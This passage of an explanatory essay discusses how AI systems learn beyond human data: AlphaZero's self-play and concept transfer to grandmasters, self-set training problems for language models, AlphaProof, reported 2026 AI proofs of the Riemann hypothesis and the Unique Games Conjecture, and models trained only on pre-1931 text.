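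3. Play both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then give the result, $z$, which is +1, 0 or −1.
4. Adjust the network so that, for the positions in the game, $\mathbf p$ moves closer to $\boldsymbol\pi$ and $v$ moves closer to $z$.

The loss that training reduces is

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol\pi^{\top}\log\mathbf p+c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

where the last term keeps the weights $\theta$ from growing too large. A better network makes the next searches better, and these give the network better targets.

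Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 2%, but the simulations that try it keep reaching good positions, so 480 of the 800 simulations start with it. Training then raises the network's probability for the sacrifice towards 60%. A majority vote would have lowered the probability because it was low to begin with, but the search can raise it because it examines what happens after the move. The program also adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so even very unlikely moves are sometimes tried.

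This is self-supervised in that nobody labels positions or moves, and the targets $\boldsymbol\pi$ come from the program's own search. But the results $z$ come from the rules, which act as a verifier. Without these results, the network would train only on its own estimates, which could become consistent but wrong, as happened with the reasoning models that were rewarded when their own answers agreed.

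Most of what AlphaZero was given was the rules of chess. It used them to determine the position after each move, when a game was over and who had won. Silver and colleagues also matched the network's inputs and outputs to the grid of the board, scaled the exploration noise to the typical number of legal moves, and counted very long games as draws. They did not give AlphaZero the stored opening moves or piece values that conventional chess programs use.

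Training took nine hours and 44 million games. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after about four hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew the other 72. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so much of its strength must have come from what the network had learned.

Much of what AlphaZero learned was already familiar to chess players. During training, it independently discovered and frequently played each of the 12 most popular human openings. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts could be accurately predicted from the network's activations, although nothing in its training encouraged it to play like a person. Researchers therefore had to separate the knowledge that people lack from the knowledge they already had.

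### Finding a concept without a name

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2023) describes a way to draw chess knowledge out of AlphaZero and teach it to grandmasters. The researchers were looking for "superhuman knowledge", by which they mean both knowledge that people don't have and new ways of reasoning with knowledge that people already have, so an unusual combination of familiar ideas counts.

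Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a direction in the network's activations, much as CCS treats truth. While CCS compares the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question, they compare two continuations of the same position from AlphaZero's search, the line that AlphaZero chose and one that the search rated as clearly worse. If the chosen line follows a plan, the concept behind the plan should be more strongly present in that line than in the other.

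Let $z_t^+$ be the activations in one layer of the network after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ the activations after $t$ moves of the worse one. (This $z$ has nothing to do with the result of the game.) The concept vector $v$ is the solution to

$$\min\|v\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v^{\top}z_t^+\ \ge\ v^{\top}z_t^-\quad\text{for every }t\le T$$

where $T$ is the length of the line. The product $v^{\top}z$ is a score for how strongly the concept is present, and the conditions require the preferred line to score at least as high at every step. $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$. Making it small sets most of them to zero, so the vector uses only the activations that it needs. This is a convex optimization problem, which means that a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck in a merely good one.

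A vector of all zeros would satisfy the conditions as written, so in practice the program presumably requires the preferred line to score higher by some margin. For plans that aim to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues also add worse lines that branch off from the preferred one after a move or two. Each of these lines adds conditions, so a vector is less likely to fit by accident or mix several concepts.

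To find positions where AlphaZero's knowledge was likely to be advanced, the researchers took two versions of it from different points in training, 75 rating points apart, and kept the positions from AlphaZero's games where the two disagreed about the best move. The stronger version would score only about 61% against the weaker one, so the differences between them are things AlphaZero learned late in training.

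Nobody has to name the concept or label any position at this stage, because the search determines which line is better. This avoids a difficulty with ICM, which needs the task described in words. But the conditions don't determine *which* difference between the lines the vector represents. It might be an important strategic idea or a detail specific to one position, and most of the vectors were of little use.

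### Testing whether a concept is useful and new

Schut and colleagues first tested whether a concept could help another player. For each vector, they searched for other positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line satisfied the same conditions. They used these positions, which they call prototypes, as examples of the concept. The student was an earlier copy of AlphaZero, saved during training, that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it on some of the prototypes to match the final version's move probabilities, then tested it on the rest.

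A student might improve just because it was learning from a stronger player, so other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They improved much less on the concept's test positions. Fifty passes over a small set of prototypes brought students to a level on the concept that ordinary self-play would have needed 10,000 to 250,000 training steps to reach.

However, students trained on prototypes also improved more on *random* positions than students trained on random positions did. The prototypes may therefore have been more instructive in general, so the result doesn't show that the whole gain came from one specific concept. The students were also earlier versions of the teacher's own network, so a concept they learn easily might be very hard for a person.

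The test of novelty compares AlphaZero's games with games between human grandmasters. Schut and colleagues ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and found the main directions of variation in each set of activations. They then measured how well a concept vector could be rebuilt from $k$ of these directions:

$$\text{novelty}=\min_{\beta}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\|^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\|^2$$

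Here $u_i^h$ and $u_i^a$ are directions from the human games and from AlphaZero's games, and $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are their best-fit coefficients. The score is positive if AlphaZero's directions leave a smaller error than the human ones. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every $k$ tested.

Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games gave some reason to expect novel concepts. In one late layer of the network, activations for positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, about 5% more than the 7,857 for positions from human games. The positions themselves did not vary more, since the figures at the network's input were 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for human games.

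Passing the test shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, perhaps only slightly, but doesn't prove that the concept is unknown to people. Grandmasters may understand ideas they seldom play, for instance because the resulting positions are too hard to handle with little time left.

The teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000.

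### Four grandmasters

The final test was on people. The four participants were all current or former world champions, from the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two studied the same set. The experiment had three phases:

1. The grandmaster tried to find the best continuation in four puzzles for each concept.
2. The grandmaster saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines.
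3. The grandmaster tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random. They gave no explanations and did not reveal which puzzles belonged together, so the grandmasters had to recognise the patterns themselves. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
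| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four grandmasters improved. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the lesson and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. That is a large gain for players at this level after seeing a dozen or so examples.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and declined on 2. Since each change is a whole number of puzzles, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain could still be statistically significant, but not by the wide margin that 0.12 implies.

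The lack of a control group is a more serious problem. The student networks were compared with other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but no grandmasters were given random positions to study. The grandmasters in the study may therefore have learned something more general, such as that the answer in this experiment was usually a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that such experienced players already look for unobvious ideas and so are harder to influence. They also mention that the puzzles varied in difficulty, which matters a lot with only four per concept. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

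The control would not have required more world champions, who are scarce, because each could have studied random AlphaZero positions in one session and a concept in another. A larger study could also use less exceptional people. *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) recruited 118 participants to measure how well language models transfer knowledge to people. However, weaker chess players might not be ready for AlphaZero's most advanced ideas, which is why Schut and colleagues chose world champions.

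### What the grandmasters may have learned

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square that helps to control the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to g5, and returned it to e3 after Black attacked it with a pawn. This took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points for six by the usual values, and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

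Grandmasters already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but according to Schut and colleagues, combining the two is new in positions like this one. In another puzzle for the same concept, a grandmaster called a move "useful" but the plan behind it "not natural". The grandmaster who studied this concept went from zero to two correct answers out of four.

The concept is hard to define exactly. Schut and colleagues admit that what its puzzles have in common may not be obvious. They tried to describe it by relating it to named concepts, and found connections to gaining space and recapturing pieces. They speculate that AlphaZero differs from human players partly because it places less weight on the value of the pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board.

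The grandmasters probably learned something, but it could have been a specific concept, several related ones or just a better feel for AlphaZero's style. People can also learn from superhuman programs without anyone extracting concepts from them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research showing that Go players improved after AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, introduced them to unconventional strategies. To show that extracting concepts adds something, an experiment would have to compare it with studying the program's games.

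### Later work on chess concepts

No one seems to have repeated the grandmaster study. DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code or games, but other researchers could use Lc0, an open-source program built on the same design. Recent work has focused on other chess models and on explanations in words.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a 270-million-parameter model that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers. This fits the idea that a strong player's most advanced representations differ from ours. It doesn't show that the deeper layers contain better concepts, since they might have discarded information the model no longer needed.

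The model's rating was about 2750 in standard chess but close to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Its knowledge was apparently tied to familiar kinds of positions. Lomasov and colleagues note that the AlphaZero study used only standard chess, so its concepts might have the same weakness.

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) addresses the lack of explanations. It scores an explanation by how well the pattern it describes carries over to new positions. Leading language models did surprisingly badly when asked to explain chess moves directly, and often just described the board. The paper's method, BinProp, looks for properties that appear in the continuation after one move but not after another, and uses them in the explanation. This nearly tripled the average score without any training. BinProp also found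 useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi (Japanese chess).

Like Schut and colleagues, Press and Golubev get their signal by comparing a better line with a worse one. BinProp's concepts are stated in ordinary language, which makes them easier to teach but might exclude ideas that have no simple description. The score is automatic, so it measures whether a pattern generalises but not whether a person can learn from it.

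### Where the knowledge came from

AlphaZero's knowledge seems to break the rule that a fixed calculation $f$ cannot add information to its input $X$. In terms of Shannon's entropy $H$, the average number of bits needed to record the outcome of a random process, the rule is

$$H\big(f(X)\big)\le H(X)$$

Training AlphaZero is a very long calculation. Its inputs are the rules of chess, a fairly short training program and some random numbers, which a computer can generate from a short number called a seed. Anyone with the program and the seed could in principle recreate the final network exactly, so the network adds almost no information to them. Its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, is also small. By either measure, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, although the network takes up megabytes and plays better than any person.

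Finzi and colleagues argue that the rules of chess and the trained network are nearly equivalent only for an observer with unlimited computing power, who could derive the network from the rules. Anyone else would need an enormous amount of computation to recreate it. AlphaZero's self-play used 5,000 specialised chips for nine hours, or 45,000 chip-hours. If a game lasts about 100 moves, counting both sides, the program ran roughly 3.5 trillion simulations.

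Epiplexity, their measure of learnable structure, takes this cost into account. Consider all the programs that can predict some data $X$ within a time limit $T$, and choose the one that gives the shortest total description:

$$P^*=\underset{P\in\mathcal P_T}{\arg\min}\ \Big\{|P|+\mathbb E\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}$$

The first term is the program's length in bits, and the second is the number of bits still needed to record the data with the program's help. For the best program $P^*$, the first term is the epiplexity of the data, and the second is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random to an observer with this time limit.

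Suppose the data are a long list of chess positions with the best move in each. With unlimited time, a short program could predict every move by working through all possible continuations, so the epiplexity would be tiny. No real computer could finish that calculation, so a program with a realistic time limit needs shortcuts, such as piece values and the signs of an unsafe king, which take many bits to write down. Self-play can be seen as a way of finding these shortcuts.

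But computation alone is not enough. A pseudorandom generator can turn a short seed into a million digits that look random to any observer with limited time. The digits have high time-bounded entropy but almost no structure, so there is next to nothing to learn from them.

Finzi and colleagues demonstrated the difference with cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells. A simple rule determines each cell's new colour from only its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The researchers ran three such rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With rule 15, the models soon learned everything there was to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress, because the result was effectively random to them. With rule 54, they kept improving as training went on and absorbed much more structure. The three rules are equally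 short and took the same amount of computation to run.

A page of rules can therefore yield a great deal of knowledge, but only if the rules' consequences contain patterns that a limited learner can find, as those of chess evidently do. Finzi and colleagues point out that high epiplexity still doesn't guarantee that what a model learns will be useful for a particular task.

Some facts about chess don't follow from its rules, such as which mistakes a tired opponent is likely to make, and AlphaZero could not have learned these from any amount of self-play.

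### What chess has and most subjects lack

AlphaZero's search could calculate the exact consequences of any move because it had the complete rules. A chemist has no equally reliable program for calculating what a new compound will do in the body. A search that uses an approximate simulation might find plans that work in the simulation only because of its errors and fail in reality.

Chess games are also quick to play. AlphaZero's search took about 40 milliseconds per move during training, so it could learn from millions of bad games. A clinical trial can take years, and few fields could tolerate that many failures. The result of a chess game is also beyond dispute, whereas historians can disagree indefinitely about the causes of a war.

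These advantages helped Schut and colleagues extract AlphaZero's knowledge, as well as helping AlphaZero acquire it. They could test for novelty because grandmasters' games provide a good record of what strong players do, and they could mark the grandmasters' answers because they had good reason to trust AlphaZero's. In a subject where nobody could check the model's answers, people who came to agree with the model more might only have learned its mistakes.

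AlphaZero's knowledge doesn't carry over to other subjects either. The same training method works for chess, shogi and Go, but *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. The method needs the rules of each new subject and separate practice in it.

Mathematics and programming come closest to meeting these conditions, since a computer can check a formal proof or run code. But they lack an opponent. In self-play, the opponent improves at the same rate as the player, so the games always have roughly the right difficulty. In mathematics, someone or something has to choose problems of the right difficulty.

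## Language models that set their own problems

Language models learning mathematics or programming usually practise on problems people have collected. If models become better than people, they may not learn much more from those problems. Several research groups have therefore had models write their own. The main difficulty is finding the right answers, since a model can easily write a problem it can't solve.

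### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, avoid this difficulty by using computer programs as problems, because running a program reveals what it does. (This Zhao is not the one who led the work on Intuitor.) The same language model sets the problems and solves them. Training repeats these steps:

1. Show the model a few problems that it wrote earlier and ask for a different one, consisting of a short Python program and an input.
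2. Run the program. Discard it if it crashes, uses software packages that could do damage, or gives different outputs when run twice. Otherwise, record the output.
3. Hide one part of the problem and have the model try to work it out, several times.
4. Use Python to check the answers.
5. Adjust the weights to make correct answers and useful problems more likely.

Suppose the program adds the two largest numbers in a list, the input is [4, 9, 1] and the output is 13. In a *deduction* task, the model gets the program and the input and predicts the output. In an *abduction* task, it gets the program and the output and must find an input that produces that output. The list [13, 0] would also be correct, because Python checks only whether the program turns it into 13. In an *induction* task, the model gets several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. Python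 then tests the program on other inputs, so one that only looks up the given examples would fail.

People supplied neither the problems nor the answers. Training started from one trivial program, which returns its input unchanged, and could have started without it. But training did depend on the Python that the model had learned in pretraining from code that people wrote.

### Problems of the right difficulty

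A model that earned a reward for every valid problem could write easy ones forever. Zhao, Wu and colleagues therefore make the reward depend on $s$, the share of attempts that solve the problem:

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A problem that the model solves in all eight attempts earns 0, one it solves six times earns 0.25, and one it solves once earns 0.875. A problem it never solves also earns 0, because the problem may be impossible and the model can't learn from failure alone.

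The formula seems to favour problems that the model can barely solve, but those often earn nothing because every attempt fails. If each of $n$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the average reward is

$$(1-p)-(1-p)^n$$

The second term is the chance that every attempt fails, in which case the problem scores 0 instead of 1. The next table gives the average for eight attempts.

| Chance of solving the problem in one attempt | Average reward for setting it |
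|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.65 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.07 |
| 0.1% | 0.007 |

Problems earn the most reward when the model solves them about a quarter of the time. As the model improves, it solves such problems more often and they earn less, so training shifts towards harder ones. Problems far beyond the model's ability earn almost no reward, so if this process creates new capabilities, it must do so gradually, building on what the model can already sometimes do.

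### Gains over the base model

Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained several models this way and tested them on three sets of programming problems and six sets of maths problems that people had written. The table gives average scores in per cent, before and after training.

| Base model | Programming | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
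| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |

Every model improved, and the larger Qwen models improved more overall than the smaller ones. The Qwen models improved more at maths than at programming, although all the training problems were programs. Models that other groups had trained on programming problems collected by people gained only 0.65 points in maths on average.

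The 7-billion-parameter Coder model averaged 50.4% across both subjects, slightly above the best similar model trained on human-collected problems, which averaged 48.6%. At maths alone, it scored lower than a model trained on 484,000 human-collected examples, which averaged 45.8%.

Much of the improvement in maths could be elicitation. The general-purpose version of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 27.5% to about 38.4% in maths after training on its own problems, while Alibaba's ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 37.0%. Two very different kinds of training led to almost the same score, which would make sense if both mostly drew out mathematics the model had learned in pretraining. Llama gained much less from training on its own problems, as it did when researchers rewarded models for agreeing with themselves. But it also gained little from maths problems collected by humans,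 so the cause may be Llama rather than the self-set problems.

The tests also allowed only one answer per problem, and the model always chose the most likely next token. The scores therefore can't show whether training gave the model a new ability or made an existing one more reliable. To find out, researchers would have to compare pass@k for the base and trained models at large $k$, as Yue and colleagues did for ordinary reinforcement learning.

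### Votes instead of programs

No program can check the answers to most questions. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai et al., 2025) therefore uses a majority vote when checking an answer is about as hard as finding it. The model gets a topic, such as algebra word problems, but no examples. It writes a question and answers it four times, and the most common answer counts as correct. The question earns a reward of 1 unless all four answers agree, which suggests it is too easy, or all four differ, which suggests it is too hard.

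For programming, the model writes five unit tests with each problem, and a solution's reward is the share of tests it passes. This is less reliable than Absolute Zero's method, in which Python computes the correct output. Here the model writes the expected output itself, and if it makes a mistake, a correct program fails the test.

The next table shows test accuracy in per cent for models with 3 billion parameters. The last column shows a control that rewarded the model only for putting its answer in the right format.

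| Task | Before | Self-set problems | Format reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1 | 94.8 | 82.6 |
| Linear equations | 44.0 | 60.0 | 55.3 |
| Programming | 32.0 | 39.1 | not applicable |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning improved. The control supports this more strongly for multiplication than for linear equations, where the format reward alone produced about 11 points of the 16-point gain and the test had only 100 questions.

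One of the paper's sample problems shows how the vote could go wrong. After 20 training steps, the model asked itself for

$$384\div(52\times 2)+7^3-111$$

The model worked out the division as 3.69 but kept only the 3, so it answered 235 instead of about 235.7. If the other answers had contained the same mistake, training would have rewarded it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method would not correct consistent mistakes like this.

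R-Zero, another method from 2025, also uses majority votes, but it trains two copies of a model, one to set questions and one to answer them. A question gets the highest reward when about half of the answers match the majority answer, whereas Chen and colleagues reward any partial disagreement equally. Both rewards favour questions at the edge of the model's ability, where a majority vote is least trustworthy. Absolute Zero does not have this conflict because it checks answers with Python, which is as reliable on hard problems as on easy ones.

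### Problems taken from documents

*SPICE* (2025) gets its answers from a large collection of web documents, so the answers depend less on what the model already believes. A "Challenger" uses a document to write a question, and a "Reasoner" has to answer it without seeing the document. SPICE outperformed self-play without documents on tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

*Dr. Zero* (2026) similarly relies on outside text. One model writes questions that take several search steps to answer, and another learns to answer them with a search tool.

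These methods work in subjects where Python can't check answers, but they are less promising for knowledge that no text contains. A document can confirm an answer only if it states or implies it. A Reasoner might learn ways of thinking that also work on open questions, but the documents could not show whether its answers to those questions were right.

### When progress stalls

On tests similar to its own problems, Absolute Zero's smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were still improving. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies the idea to questions about images. The average score of its model with 8 billion parameters rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds of training on visual maths, and to 56.6% after five. Neither result shows where the larger models would stop improving.

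It is harder to judge how long the voting methods keep working. Chen and colleagues trained for only 100 steps and reported the best test accuracy during training, so their figures would not show a later decline. In He and colleagues' experiments, the most carefully tuned majority-vote training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Progress can stall if the model keeps writing the same kinds of problem. When Chen and colleagues had a model write 6,400 arithmetic problems in advance, the problems were less varied than those written during training, and the model learned less from them. Yet a model that never learned to write better problems scored 93.4% at multiplication, almost as high as the 94.8% scored by one that did. The advantage of learning to set problems was larger for programming, at about five points. Most of the improvement may have come from practice on fairly ordinary problems.

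Chen and colleagues, like Zhao, Wu and colleagues, report their main results as accuracy rather than pass@k at large $k$, so it is unclear how far either method extends what a model can do.

### AlphaProof

Mathematics has a verifier as strict as the rules of chess. Lean is a programming language in which people or programs write proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step and reject any proof with a gap, however convincing it looks.

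*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned from Lean. AlphaProof first needed a large supply of statements to prove, so a model based on Google's Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Some translations presumably changed the meaning, but a mistranslated problem can still be useful practice because it is an exact mathematical claim and Lean can check a proof of it.

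AlphaProof then learned to find proofs through reinforcement learning modelled on AlphaZero. It searches for a sequence of steps that Lean accepts. Training on the successful proofs, which no person has to write, makes similar steps more likely in later searches.

For especially hard problems, AlphaProof also trains on variants of the problem it is trying to solve. As an invented example, suppose the target is an inequality about any number of positive numbers. A variant might deal with only three numbers, ask for a weaker bound or add a helpful assumption. If AlphaProof has a one-in-a-million chance of proving the target on each attempt, it could search for a long time without a success to learn from. But it might prove one of the variants in 5% of its attempts. Training on those proofs could make the next variant easier, and eventually enable AlphaProof to prove the target.

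This is called *test-time reinforcement learning*, a name Zuo and colleagues also gave their majority-vote method. Both methods train on the test itself, but AlphaProof's reward comes from Lean, so a wrong answer can't earn a reward just because it is common. The variants serve the same purpose as Absolute Zero's problems of intermediate difficulty, except that they all relate to one target.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. Together, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system solved four, which Nature Asia (2025) describes as equivalent to a silver medallist's score. The organisers choose new problems each year, so the solutions are very unlikely to have been in AlphaProof's training data. But the organisers already knew the solutions, and the best human contestants could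 find them too.

AlphaProof's reinforcement learning needed problems written by people, though it needed no human-written proofs. The original million problems reflect what people find interesting and, presumably, what they can solve. Lean also comes with Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that mathematicians have written and checked.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that nobody knew how to prove. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, which concerns the zeta function. For numbers $s$ with a real part above 1, the function is

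$$\zeta(s)=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n^s}$$

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to the other complex numbers except $s=1$. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood cases, the function is zero only at points with a real part of ½. These points determine how regularly the prime numbers occur.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved the hypothesis exactly as Mathlib states it, rather than a subtly different statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted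 the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports further checks, covering the nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results on which the theorem depends. The checks also confirmed a more general version of the hypothesis. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of the proof with only about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

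The training text can't have contained a known proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because there was none. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a different proof without AI, and had shared a draft of about 900 pages with other mathematicians months earlier. But *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Masullo considered the draft far from ready.

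### The Unique Games Conjecture

OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question about how hard some problems are for computers. In a unique game, each variable can take one of $k$ values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. For example, with $k=7$, the variables could be the days of the week on which events fall, and a constraint could be "Event B falls three days after event A in the weekly cycle".

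If all the constraints can hold at once, a solution is easy to find. Choose a value for one variable, follow the constraints to the others, and start again with another value if this leads to a contradiction. The conjecture concerns games in which a few constraints must fail. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and a large enough $k$, it states that distinguishing these two cases is NP-hard:

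- some assignment satisfies at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the constraints;
- no assignment satisfies more than a share $\delta$.

For many practical optimization problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

OpenAI released the proof on 6 October 2026 as part of a set of 722 manuscripts, which its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an "internal frontier model". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Some of the manuscripts, including the one proving the Unique Games Conjecture, came with a Lean proof.

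The proof does not seem to be a small variation on earlier work. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as writing that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing a value as a long string, so that checking a few symbols can reveal whether the string is valid. Researchers had used other codes for this purpose, and Moshkovitz still suspected that there might be a proof that uses a more natural code.

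Another result in the release suggests that the model did more than repeat what experts believed. In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation on its quantum bits, given a suitable source of yes-or-no answers. OpenAI's model proved that it could, though Aaronson notes that most researchers had expected the opposite.

### What the proofs show about self-supervision

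These proofs show that AI systems can reach knowledge that appears in no text, but it is much less clear which part of the training made this possible. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published full accounts of how they trained the models. Commercial language models generally learn from human text, human feedback and automatically checked problems, and nobody outside the companies can separate the effects of the three. It is also unknown whether the models practised on problems they had set themselves.

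People contributed directly to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In an announcement quoted by Mowshowitz, Alpöge describes working with Claude to combine two ideas in a simplified setting, one of them already new and surprising. Alpöge then guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem. Claude went on to supply many of the important steps and, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument is based on one that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used for a related theorem. Alpöge's timeline begins with another of OpenAI's results from 6 October, so one AI system's discovery may have helped another system.

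The Unique Games proof may have needed less guidance. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI produced most of the results it posted by giving one prompt to one AI agent. But people had already stated the conjecture precisely and spent more than two decades developing methods for attacking it. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried to publish their own milestone result after hearing rumours of the AI proof.

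Both theorems are therefore cases where the ingredients are available but the derivation is missing. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof lists published results that the Lean version uses. Choosing and combining such results was an extraordinary achievement, but it doesn't show that a model could have found the proof without the human mathematics in its training data.

Both proofs also had a reliable checker. With unlimited computing power, a checker alone would be enough, because a computer could write out every possible text and have Lean test each one. This is infeasible in practice, since an alphabet of 50 characters allows about $10^{170}$ texts of only 100 characters, and even the short version of the Riemann proof has 76,000 lines. The models must therefore have been very good at choosing which steps to try. They could have learned this by predicting human text, practising on checked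 problems, or both.

Lean can confirm a proof without making it understandable. The day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. Rubinstein, with help from three AI systems, wrote a 265-page draft guide to the Riemann proof within two days of its release. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler-looking claims but does not prove any outright. People can therefore be sure of the theorem well before they know why it is true. In a subject without a proof checker, they would have to understand a model's argument or test its conclusion another way before relying on it.

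To find out what self-supervision contributes, researchers would have to control what goes into the training. They could train otherwise identical models with and without self-set problems, then compare how many new theorems each can prove in a very large number of attempts. Nobody seems to have done this at the scale of the 2026 systems. A cheaper approach is to restrict the pretraining text, for example to writing from before a known discovery, and see what a model can work out from it.

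## Language models trained only on old books and newspapers

Python first appeared in 1991, so a language model trained only on text from before 1931 can't have seen any. If it writes a working Python program, it must have learned how some other way. This avoids a problem with most of the earlier experiments. The answers people know are often somewhere in the training text, and people can't mark a model's attempt at a question if they don't know the answer. With an early cutoff date, they can test the model on things people learned after the training text was written.

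According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915.

Einstein already had a good deal to work with in 1911. Special relativity dates from 1905, and in 1907 he had the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's laws predict. The mathematics of curved spaces existed too, although much of it was in German, French and Italian. Passing the test therefore requires a very difficult derivation from published work, much like the 2026 proofs, except that the result is a new physical theory.

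The model has to be trained from scratch on old text. Telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1911 would take less compute, but Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn in *Time Machine Experiments* that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when it affects the answer only indirectly.

### Talkie

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest such model they know of. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that date because American works from before then are out of copyright. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation.

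Talkie is unsuitable for Hassabis's test because its training text includes 15 years of writing about general relativity. Levine and colleagues suggest later inventions and discoveries as targets, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent on photocopying. So far they have reported simpler tests.

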